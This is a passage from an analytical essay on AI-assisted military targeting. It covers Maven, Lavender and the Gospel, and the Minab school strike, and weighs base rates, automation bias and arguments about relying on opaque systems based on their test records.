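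The most important difference is probably that real threats are rare. Advice was right about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments, but only 90 of 10,089 alerts were correct in the earlier example of a million vehicle tracks. If analysts accepted correct and false alerts at the same rates as the rested sonar operators accepted correct and false circles, they would accept about 70 of the real threats and 2,680 of the false alerts, so fewer than 3 per cent of the accepted alerts would be right. Real analysts would surely notice that nearly all the alerts were false and start rejecting more. They would then pass on fewer innocent people as threats, but they would also dismiss more of the 90 real threats, and an experiment in which half the advice is right can't be used to predict how many.

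## What is known about these systems in military use?

Armed forces publish very little about how their staff handle alerts. Most public information comes from anonymous sources, survivors and outside investigators. It concerns the American Project Maven, two Israeli systems used in Gaza, and the US campaign in Iran in 2026. Only Maven's detection software is well documented as using deep networks. The deadliest single strike in this record, on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, seems to have begun with an old database entry.

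### Two kinds of software called Maven

The name Maven refers to two things. One is the set of object detectors the project began with in 2017, which the US Department of Defense described as deep learning with neural networks. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows data from many sources on one screen. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military staff can use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging, finishing in minutes what used to take hours or days.

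A report that "Maven" contributed to a strike doesn't show that a deep network found the target, because the Maven Smart System can also display a site that somebody entered into a database years ago.

The detection algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The software was trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia before it went to Baledogle airbase there, where US special forces were stationed. The number of strikes it has assisted is classified.

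In 2024 Bloomberg reported some Pentagon figures on Maven's accuracy. According to Air Force Times's summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The Air Force Times article also quotes Matviyuk, speaking from Ukraine's experience, as saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

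A detector that is worse than a person can still be useful because it can cover more footage. If analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the footage and find 84 per cent of the vehicles in it, they will find 8.4 per cent of all the vehicles. Software that processes all the footage and finds 60 per cent of the vehicles will find about seven times as many. But the published figures include no false alarm rate, so they don't show what share of Maven's alerts were right. They are also at least two years old, and the current models may be much better.

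### The van at Barisha

The most detailed public account of a Maven detection that led to an attack concerns Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided a compound there to reach Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends.

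Shabibi, again relying on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle people had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the friends' vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

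Maven's detectors were deep networks, so the algorithm was very probably one too, but no public record identifies the model. It is also unknown what the commander saw on the screen, whether the detection came with a score, and how many seconds or minutes passed before the order.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The dispute is over whether the people in it were a threat, which a vehicle detector cannot determine. A faithful heat map would have highlighted the van, which everybody could already see. The commander needed to know who was inside and why they were driving south, but most of the equipment that might have helped was pointed at the compound.

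Even so, the software may have been decisive, because people would probably not have attacked the van if they had not noticed it. A better detector shows a commander more possible threats, which can lead to more mistaken attacks if the means of identifying them do not also improve. This is a possible reading of one incident, and it depends on a single book's account of what the software did.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

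In an Airwars investigation published in November 2026, Shabibi reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased with Maven's introduction, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, so the two versions count as one source.

The finding is a fair response to the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, because anyone who makes that claim should be able to point to an improvement. But it does not show that Maven caused the increase, since several other things changed at about the same time.

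The Intercept (2020) reported that nine months earlier, in March 2017, President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This loosened the rules for strikes by removing a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Looser rules would probably increase civilian deaths with or without new software.

The number of strikes also rose. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose work is in Airwars' archive under *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Nearly all of Trump's first year had passed before Maven arrived.

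More strikes can mean more deaths even if each strike becomes safer, because

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

Suppose 20 strikes in one period killed an average of 0.5 civilians each, and 60 strikes in the next killed an average of 0.3. Total civilian deaths would rise from 10 to 18, although deaths per strike fell by 40 per cent. Counting deaths per strike corrects for the number of strikes but not for the looser rules, which allowed commanders to approve riskier strikes.

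Civilian deaths are hard to count. In 2019 US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that on the same day Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. Experts told The Intercept that under relaxed standards the military may count more dead civilians as combatants. If so, the official count of civilian deaths could fall even if the actual number rose.

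A stronger comparison would set Somalia against a similar campaign that did not use Maven. If D is the number of civilian deaths per strike, the estimated effect would be

(D after − D before) in Somalia − (D after − D before) in the other campaign

Yemen is the obvious comparison for Somalia, since strikes increased there too. Comparing the two would show Maven's effect on harm only if US forces did not use Maven in Yemen, which no public source establishes, and if harm in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The most direct evidence would be a list of the Somali strikes that began with a Maven detection. Researchers could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules, although commanders might have used the software mainly for harder cases.

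### Lavender and the Gospel

The main reporting on Gaza concerns a system that lists people, and it is harder to establish what an alert means for a person than for a vehicle. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the system, called Lavender, in +972 Magazine, using interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Features that raised a score included sharing a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often.

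These officers said the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or learn why the system had chosen a name. A separate system alerted them when a man on the list entered his home, and the army often bombed him there, with his family.

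At 20 seconds each, one person could go through all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Checking that each person was male would remove few of them, because most of the mistakes the officers described had nothing to do with sex. The officers mentioned police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's former phone.

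The 10 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. It depended on what the checkers counted as membership. An officer who had worked with the developers said that the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". The figure also applied only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. The officers said that commanders later moved the threshold to get more targets, which would normally make the list less accurate.

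The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said it had produced 100 targets in a day, when analysts used to produce 50 in a year. The Israeli military has said the aim is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is reassuring if the person reaches the conclusion separately, but if she mostly follows the recommendation, the two will nearly always match, however many of the buildings are wrong. An officer told +972 in 2023 that there was no time to examine targets in depth and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

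The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to see whether it meets the legal conditions. The two accounts disagree most sharply about what officers did in practice. Written rules might require an independent examination even if officers in the first weeks of the war spent 20 seconds on it. Only the records of individual approvals could show how often that happened.

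Later reporting added more context than proof. The Guardian's story was not independent confirmation, because the paper had seen the officers' testimony before publication. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that an internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic-language AI systems misunderstood important slang. That month the New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct remained lawful. As in Somalia, looser rules, rather than software, could explain much of the harm.

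None of these accounts shows that Lavender or the Gospel is a deep network. Other machine-learning models, such as SKYNET's random forest, can also score people by features learned from known militants. If the officers are right about the 20 seconds, the type of model hardly mattered at the review stage, because they had no time to read even a perfect explanation.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ, and the one from Iranian state media is higher. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed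 war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

The school was next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that no missile had strayed from the compound. In Suchman's terms, the weapon accurately hit the place the planners had chosen, but they were wrong about what that place was.

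#### How the school became a target

The first official explanation came within two weeks, when a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault and pointed to old targeting data, the New York Times reported. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error, according to a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The site was on an American target list as a military facility.

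Public information would have contradicted the list. The school had a website for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer with only the old information and a current image, and no earlier image for comparison, would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

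Other sources say that reviewers did have reason to question the target. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three people told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. The people who approved the strike may never have seen the alerts or the note, because others had handled the record earlier. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official says that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

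Many organisations now give outdated intelligence as the cause, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because much of the case comes from a small number of anonymous officials. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to the findings in the New York Times. The UN mission asked American officials for information and received no reply. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a passage in which the mission cites civil society organisations for the view that old intelligence was the most likely explanation. That explanation does fit the physical evidence well. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the compound, as one would expect if planners believed that all of them belonged to the Revolutionary Guard.

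The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, committed recklessly because the United States had not properly verified the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission's finding is about what commanders should have checked and does not establish what any software did.

#### What AI contributed

Officials initially told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was an ordinary human one. The newspaper explained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

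In October, Bloomberg published a fuller account, summarised by EconoTimes, from people involved in the internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much, and work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding.

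The two accounts are compatible, because an old record can introduce an error that software passes on and people fail to catch. Both sets of sources may also have reasons to stress one part of the story, since officials who depend on Maven would prefer to blame the record, while staff who handled it might prefer to blame Maven.

Claude is a deep network, so one was available somewhere in the targeting process, but no published account says that a deep network selected or ranked the school. "Recommended" could equally describe the output of a trained model or of a rule that listed every Revolutionary Guard site within range of a missile.

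#### What old data implies for the argument from opacity

If the published accounts are right, better explanations of neural networks would probably not have saved the school. A completely faithful explanation of the Smart System's recommendation might have been that the military database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Any officer could have understood that, but the listing was out of date. An accurate explanation of a system's output does not show that the information behind it is true.

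Minab is therefore poor evidence that opaque networks cause wrongful strikes. If Bloomberg's sources are right that staff trusted the recommendations too much, it is better evidence of automation bias, which can also occur with software whose workings people can read.

Opacity may still have mattered if the recommendation appeared without the age and origin of the record behind it. A reviewer might then have counted one old entry twice, as a reader of the SKYNET slides might have done with Zaidan's place on the watch list. This kind of opacity is shallow in Müller's sense, because the military had the dates and could have shown them on the screen.

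A deep network might even have helped by comparing old and new satellite images and flagging the new walls. An analyst could have checked the result by looking at the two pictures, so the network would not have needed to explain how it recognised a wall. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

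More checks will help only if staff have time to act on the results. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored the warnings they already had.

### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned that the machines could work faster than people can check the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

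They argued that a person can approve a target without having any real chance to reject it. If ten officers spent 30 minutes approving a list of 1,000 sites, each site would get 18 seconds of one officer's attention, about as long as the Israeli officer said he spent on a name. In that time an officer might notice an obvious mistake in the display, but could not look up the school's website or ask for older satellite images.

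The testimony warned of a risk but did not measure how American officers behave. The warning is plausible given the experiments in which people reversed correct answers to agree with a random machine, and given what Bloomberg's sources said about Minab. But a quick final approval may follow weeks of careful work by other people. Planners can study a fixed site such as a compound long before a war, which makes a short review on the day matter less. The danger at Minab was that everyone at the end of the process could assume somebody earlier had checked, when the earlier check was years old.

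Congress may not know how much human approval strikes receive. Asked whether a person is always involved in approving them, Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, replied, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it" (NOTUS, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reviews the new safeguards that members of Congress have since proposed. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for members to put to defence officials.

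### Which cases become public

A wrong alert usually becomes public only after a strike has killed people, and then only if survivors, reporters or officials come forward. Barakat survived and spoke to NPR, but the software's part in the attack stayed secret for almost seven years. When an analyst correctly dismisses an alert, nobody outside the agency is likely to hear of it. They are also unlikely to hear of a threat the software missed, unless an attack follows and somebody traces it to the missed threat.

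The public cases therefore cannot establish an error rate. One known mistake could be the only one in 100,000 alerts, or one of 1,000 mistakes, the rest of which nobody investigated. The cases also cannot show whether the software is better or worse than the analysts it assists, because people without software also bomb the wrong buildings, and those mistakes become public just as unevenly.

They can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, and sometimes the step at which it happened. Even this depends on records that governments have not made public.

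| Case | Was a deep network involved? | Records that could show the software's part |
|---|---|---|
| Barisha | Very probably, to detect the vehicle | The video and detection on the commander's screen, and the time of the order |
| Somalia | Very probably, to detect objects, but in an unknown number of strikes | A list of the strikes that followed a Maven detection |
| Lavender | Not established | The type of model, the threshold on each date, and the sample behind the 90 per cent |
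| The Gospel | Not established | The recommendations that analysts rejected, and their reasons |
| Minab | Not established for the choice of the school | The history of the site's database entry, and the Smart System's log for that day |

Many of these records for Minab are probably in the Pentagon's inquiry. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April 2026 and that lawmakers demanded their release in July. By late October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

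Secrecy makes it harder for both the military and critics of these systems to support their claims. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its AI tools had reduced harm to civilians and made human decisions more accurate, and supporters of Maven make similar claims. These claims may be true, but only the armed forces hold the records that could confirm them, and so far they have mostly released figures on speed and numbers of users.

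## Is a good test record enough if nobody can explain the system?

Even if the armed forces published their records and these showed very few errors, analysts might still be unable to explain a single alert. Philosophers disagree about how much that would matter. Some hold that an accurate record can justify relying on a system, as it does with a medicine when nobody understands how it works. Others hold that people who cannot give reasons for a grave act, such as a strike or an arrest, cannot justify it, however good the system's record is.

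### Trusting a result without checking the steps

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes the usual definitions of epistemic opacity, which come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know every element that matters to whether she should believe its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if human limits make it impossible for her to know them all.

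Durán and Formanek divide this knowledge into access and surveyability. Access requires that an analyst can get at the steps, and surveyability requires that she can check them in the time a person has. The toy network with two hidden units meets both requirements. AlexNet doesn't meet the second, because reading its 60 million weights at one per second, day and night, would take almost two years.

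Humphreys attributed the opacity of computations to their speed. In a 2004 passage quoted by Durán (2025) in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, he wrote that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. This is plausible for a weather simulation, whose equations were written by people, but much less so for a trained network. Engineers can already print every step of the network's computation without learning what in the pickup clip mattered.

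Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a large computation even though nobody can survey its steps. If justification required surveying the steps, essential opacity would lead to scepticism, because nobody could justifiably believe the results. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone with a reliable espresso machine has good reason to expect a good cup tomorrow without taking the machine apart.

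Goldman's theory does not require the person to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have to show that it is, so their version, computational reliabilism, lists four sources of evidence.

| Evidence of reliability | What it involves | What it could mean for the pickup alert |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program computes what its designers intended, and that its results match measurements | Comparing alerts with what search teams dug up |
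| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether differently built models agree | Training several networks of different design on different footage |
| History of successes and failures | Knowing how the same techniques did before | Knowing how similar detectors performed in earlier campaigns |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge the assumptions and the plausible range of results | Asking bomb disposal officers how people bury devices |

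Two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people and the other represented whole populations linked by travel, yet both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models could have gone wrong in different ways. For example, five networks trained on the same watermarked clips might agree because all five had learned to recognize the watermark.

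Durán and Formanek concede that each source of evidence must itself be reliable, and that they cannot say where this chain ends. In intelligence it may end at a doubtful label. Durán discusses a network that supposedly told criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. He denies that it was reliable, because the accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, without any model of criminality. Computational reliabilism therefore requires much more than a high test score. By the same standard, a network that reproduced the label "suspicious gathering" 95 per cent of the time would not be reliable until somebody had defended the label.

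### The argument from medicine

Several writers on medical AI have argued that insisting on interpretable systems, even when they are less accurate, may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) describe and answer this argument in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

The argument starts from medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive theories, on the other hand, have led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, careful testing is a better guide than explanation where people understand causes poorly, and choosing a less accurate system because it is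 easier to explain will lead to more deaths.

Intelligence agencies also understand causes poorly, since nobody has a complete theory of how people prepare a bombing. But the argument for relying on a test record depends on trials. Researchers can give lithium to some patients and not to others, then compare the results. An agency could likewise give alerts to half of its analysts, but it would often never learn which half had judged more roadside stops correctly.

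A good test record also supports using a network only in the way it was tested. Suppose a network gives low scores to stops on a heavily patrolled road, where bombs are rare because of the patrols. Those scores are accurate while the patrols continue. A commander who withdrew the patrols because of the low scores would be using the network for a decision that no test had covered, and nobody could tell this from its error rate.

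The question is unsettled even in medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The fraud experiments, which were outside medicine, gave little support to the claim about accuracy. After reviewing both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. On these grounds, an alert that only tells an analyst to replay a clip is easier to defend than one that leads straight to a strike.

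### The charge of a double standard

Human experts are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. It quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. People are also often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards.

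Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces Zerilli and colleagues' argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This summary is blunter than the original. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they doubt the value of explanations that describe a system's inner workings. They would prefer explanations like those people give one another, which usually pick out the most important consideration and defend it in a few sentences.

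Nobody can inspect the workings of an expert's brain either, but a person's reason can be useful even if it did not cause her judgement. A human watcher who reports that the men kept looking over their shoulders may be wrong about what first made her suspicious, but the analyst can replay the clip, and if the men did look over their shoulders, that is evidence. A score of 0.87 on its own gives the analyst nothing similar to check. A language model's written reason does give her something to check, provided that she can compare it with the original reports, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A reason like that would still be a poor guide to when the model will go wrong.

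Even if analysts' judgments were as hard to explain as a network's, that would not be reason enough to trust the network on its test record alone. A flaw in a network affects every clip in every command that uses it, far more than any one analyst watches. People also know from experience how other people make mistakes, but little of that experience prepares them for a network that detects an object in pure static with high confidence. And agencies expect their experts to support their hunches. British analysts have to record their sources for a later audit, so asking for checkable evidence behind a machine's alert extends a rule that people already work under.

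### When an error is grave

Durán recounts that Humphreys himself came to see rare but serious mistakes as a reason not to judge reliability by success rate alone. Suppose a face recognition system has always identified the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. One error hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys held that a serious enough error could be grounds for no longer considering the system reliable. He called such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

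Durán's reply depends on whether the error was random. If it was, perhaps because of a passing fault in the computation, users may keep trusting the system. If the same error recurs when they run the program again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and they should look for what was inadequate, incorrect or missing in the evidence of the system's reliability. Durán gives the example of NarxCare, software that flagged a patient as a drug user because it counted her pets' prescriptions, which were in her name. Nobody assessing the software's reliability had considered that possibility.

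This is good advice for repairing a system, but allowing for bad luck will seldom help with a trained classifier, which normally gives the same clip the same score each time. The clip of the men mending the water pipe would score 0.87 on every run. The search for the missing evidence also begins after the error, and by then a strike may already have killed people.

Severity can instead determine how sure someone must be before acting. Let B be the good done by acting on a real threat, H the harm done by acting on a false one, and p the chance that the alert is right. Acting does more good than harm on average when

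p > H / (H + B)

If killing an innocent person is 99 times as bad as stopping a real threat is good, an alert must have more than a 99 per cent chance of being right to justify a strike. If finding a bomb does 1,000 times as much good as a five-minute check does harm, the chance need only exceed 0.1 per cent to justify the check. By this rule, the earlier alerts that were right 0.89 per cent of the time justify the check but not a strike.

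Some people would say that even being right 99% of the time is not enough. Imagine that 99 of every 100 trucks on a desert track at night carry weapons, and the other carries a family. A commander who fires on the next truck will probably be right, but any reason he has to fire would apply equally to the family's truck. On this view, a grave act against someone requires a reason specific to that person, and a system's success rate cannot provide one because it describes a whole class of cases.

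Someone who cares only about expected harm will reject that requirement. But it fits the law of war better than the formula does, because civilians generally lose their protection through their own conduct. It is also less demanding than it first appears, because the reason could come from outside the network, such as from the video, an informant or a search of the truck. The requirement hardly applies to an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard, so a strong test record might justify shooting one down automatically.

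People who act on a computer's results owe others an explanation of why they believed those results. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on computational reliabilism, argues that they cannot just assume the results are correct, because an error could easily have significant moral and legal consequences. An officer who relies on a test record therefore has to know what the tests covered.

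### What a clean test can show

Suppose a network makes no errors in 300 trials. If its true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. An error rate of 1 per cent would produce one about 5 per cent of the time, so the test cannot rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the highest rate still compatible with n clean trials is

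e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Small error rates matter a great deal when threats are rare. The table shows the formula applied to false alarms in the earlier example, where the system caught 90 of the 100 threats among a million vehicle tracks.

| Harmless clips tested, with no false alarms | Highest false alarm rate not ruled out | False alerts per million tracks at that rate | Share of alerts that would be right |
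|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 | 47% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. But an agency would have to test the system on some 30,000 harmless clips without one false alarm to be confident that about half its alerts were right.

Testing for missed threats is harder because it requires real threats. To rule out a miss rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the network would have to catch all 29 threats in a test of 29. The NSA had only seven known couriers for SKYNET. Even if its classifier had found all seven, the result would have been compatible, at the same confidence level, with missing 35 per cent of couriers.

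The trials must also be independent. If 300 clips come from ten flights, and the errors depend mainly on the weather and camera angle of each flight, the test is closer to ten trials than 300. A system that makes no errors in ten trials could still have an error rate of 26 per cent.

### The Air Force's target recogniser

No number of trials shows how a network will perform under conditions that the test left out. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was "maybe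 about 25 percent".

The program's confidence in its answers was 90 per cent while it was getting about three-quarters of them wrong, but people sometimes retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25. Simpson said the program had performed well under perfect conditions, but the article gives neither a figure for that performance nor the number of images in the test. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas Defense One described a test.

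The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so the account does not show which of them caused the trouble. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that such failures occur when training images come mostly from one viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Developers may generate artificial images instead, but then somebody has to test whether a system that works on those also works on real ones.

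A reliabilist can explain this case by saying that the program was reliable only for the original sensor and angle. An agency could record those limits and block alerts outside them. This works for a camera angle, which the aircraft can log, but not for a change that nobody has noticed.

### Why intelligence agencies have weak records

Agencies could build strong test records for simple object detectors. They can fly drones over their own trucks, in different weather and at different heights, and count the errors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an official named Cropsey makes a related point about restricted uses of AI, where operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like.

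Records for threat alerts are much weaker, partly because agencies often never learn whether an alert was right. Suppose a network issues 1,000 alerts and the agency eventually establishes the facts about 100 of them, of which 80 were right. Accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if every unresolved alert was wrong, to 98 per cent, if every one was right. The resolved alerts, which were 80 per cent accurate, are unlikely to be typical, since officers investigate the most alarming alerts most thoroughly.

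Missed threats are even harder to count, because analysts follow up only the tracks that produce alerts. In the example of a million tracks, the system missed ten threats among the 989,911 tracks that produced no alert. Analysts checking those tracks at random would have to examine about 99,000, on average, for each threat they found. At five minutes per track, this would take one person about four years. Checking only the tracks that scored just below the threshold would be quicker, but would not reveal threats that the network had scored near zero.

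Unlike the tumours that a hospital scanner looks for, opponents can also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Bombers who notice that patrols follow night-time digging may start digging by day, dressed as a road crew. The more often the agency acts on its alerts, the more chances they have to notice. A test record from last year may then describe behaviour that opponents have since abandoned because the network detected it.

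Alerts can also distort the data used to train and test the next version. Suppose people plant 100 bombs, half by night and half by day, and the network catches 45 of the night cases but only five of the day cases. If nobody discovers the other 50, the agency's file of confirmed threats contains 50 cases, 90 per cent of them at night. Testing the network on that file would suggest that it catches every threat, although it missed half. If the developers also treat all clips without alerts as harmless, they will train the next version to ignore daytime bombers.

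Testing can still be useful despite these problems. The National Academies, in a study of testing for Air Force AI, state that end users will judge a system against performance before AI. By that standard, a network would not need a perfect record to be worth using. An agency could compare how analysts perform with and without the network on old cases, but the results would not show how either group would do on threats the agency never discovered.

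### Practised judgement

Two papers from 2026 discuss how people can act well when they use systems that will remain opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation without relying on a rule. In their example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and someone reviews the video, sees no weapon and stops the error from going further.

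Their default is not to use an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload drain and rest restores. A commander should consider handing work to an opaque system only if she expects otherwise to run out of judgement before making all her critical decisions. She should first look for a more predictable system or a subordinate who could do the work, and she should not use any system without some understanding of the mistakes it makes. If she lacks the judgement to make this choice, her superiors should take it away from her.

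Wood and Rebera add that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left. If she has more, she delegated too much. This rule is meant to stop her skills from decaying, but it leaves her no reserve for a surprise. It also requires her to know how tired she is. The sonar operators who had been awake all night were more confident in their false alarms than when they were rested, which suggests that tired people may misjudge their own fatigue.

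The default also has limited use for an analyst, because her agency decides whether to run the network and she often couldn't watch all the video without it. She can still use practical judgement on each alert, but intuition improves reliably only when a person makes many similar judgements and soon learns which were right. An analyst who identifies vehicles can get that feedback from clearer pictures, but one who decides whether digging was hostile may not find out for months, if ever. After several years, that second analyst may be much more confident in her judgement without being any more accurate.

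### Learning a system's habits

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the people who work with opaque systems to the handlers of military dogs. A handler cannot explain what happens in a dog's brain, but learns when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks familiarity matters more than transparency. He wants handlers of AI systems to be present during training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or "break" the system. After an operation, they would help technicians work out what went wrong. Each handler would also be responsible for what the system did.

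There is some evidence that analysts can acquire this kind of knowledge, as the signals collector interviewed by Dorton and Harper had done.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Unlike one dog's mistake, a fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines, like one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Familiarity does not guarantee good predictions, even with pets, so handlers also need some technical knowledge.

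A more serious difficulty is that analysts get less feedback from a network than handlers and trainers get from a dog. A handler can see the dog hesitate, and a trainer who has hidden the explosives knows at once whether the dog was right. A network's score may look the same whether it is right or badly wrong, as the Air Force program's did, and few of NGA Maven's 20,000 users could have been present when it was trained. Wood and Rebera also point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, after which some of what an analyst has learned about its behavior may no longer apply.

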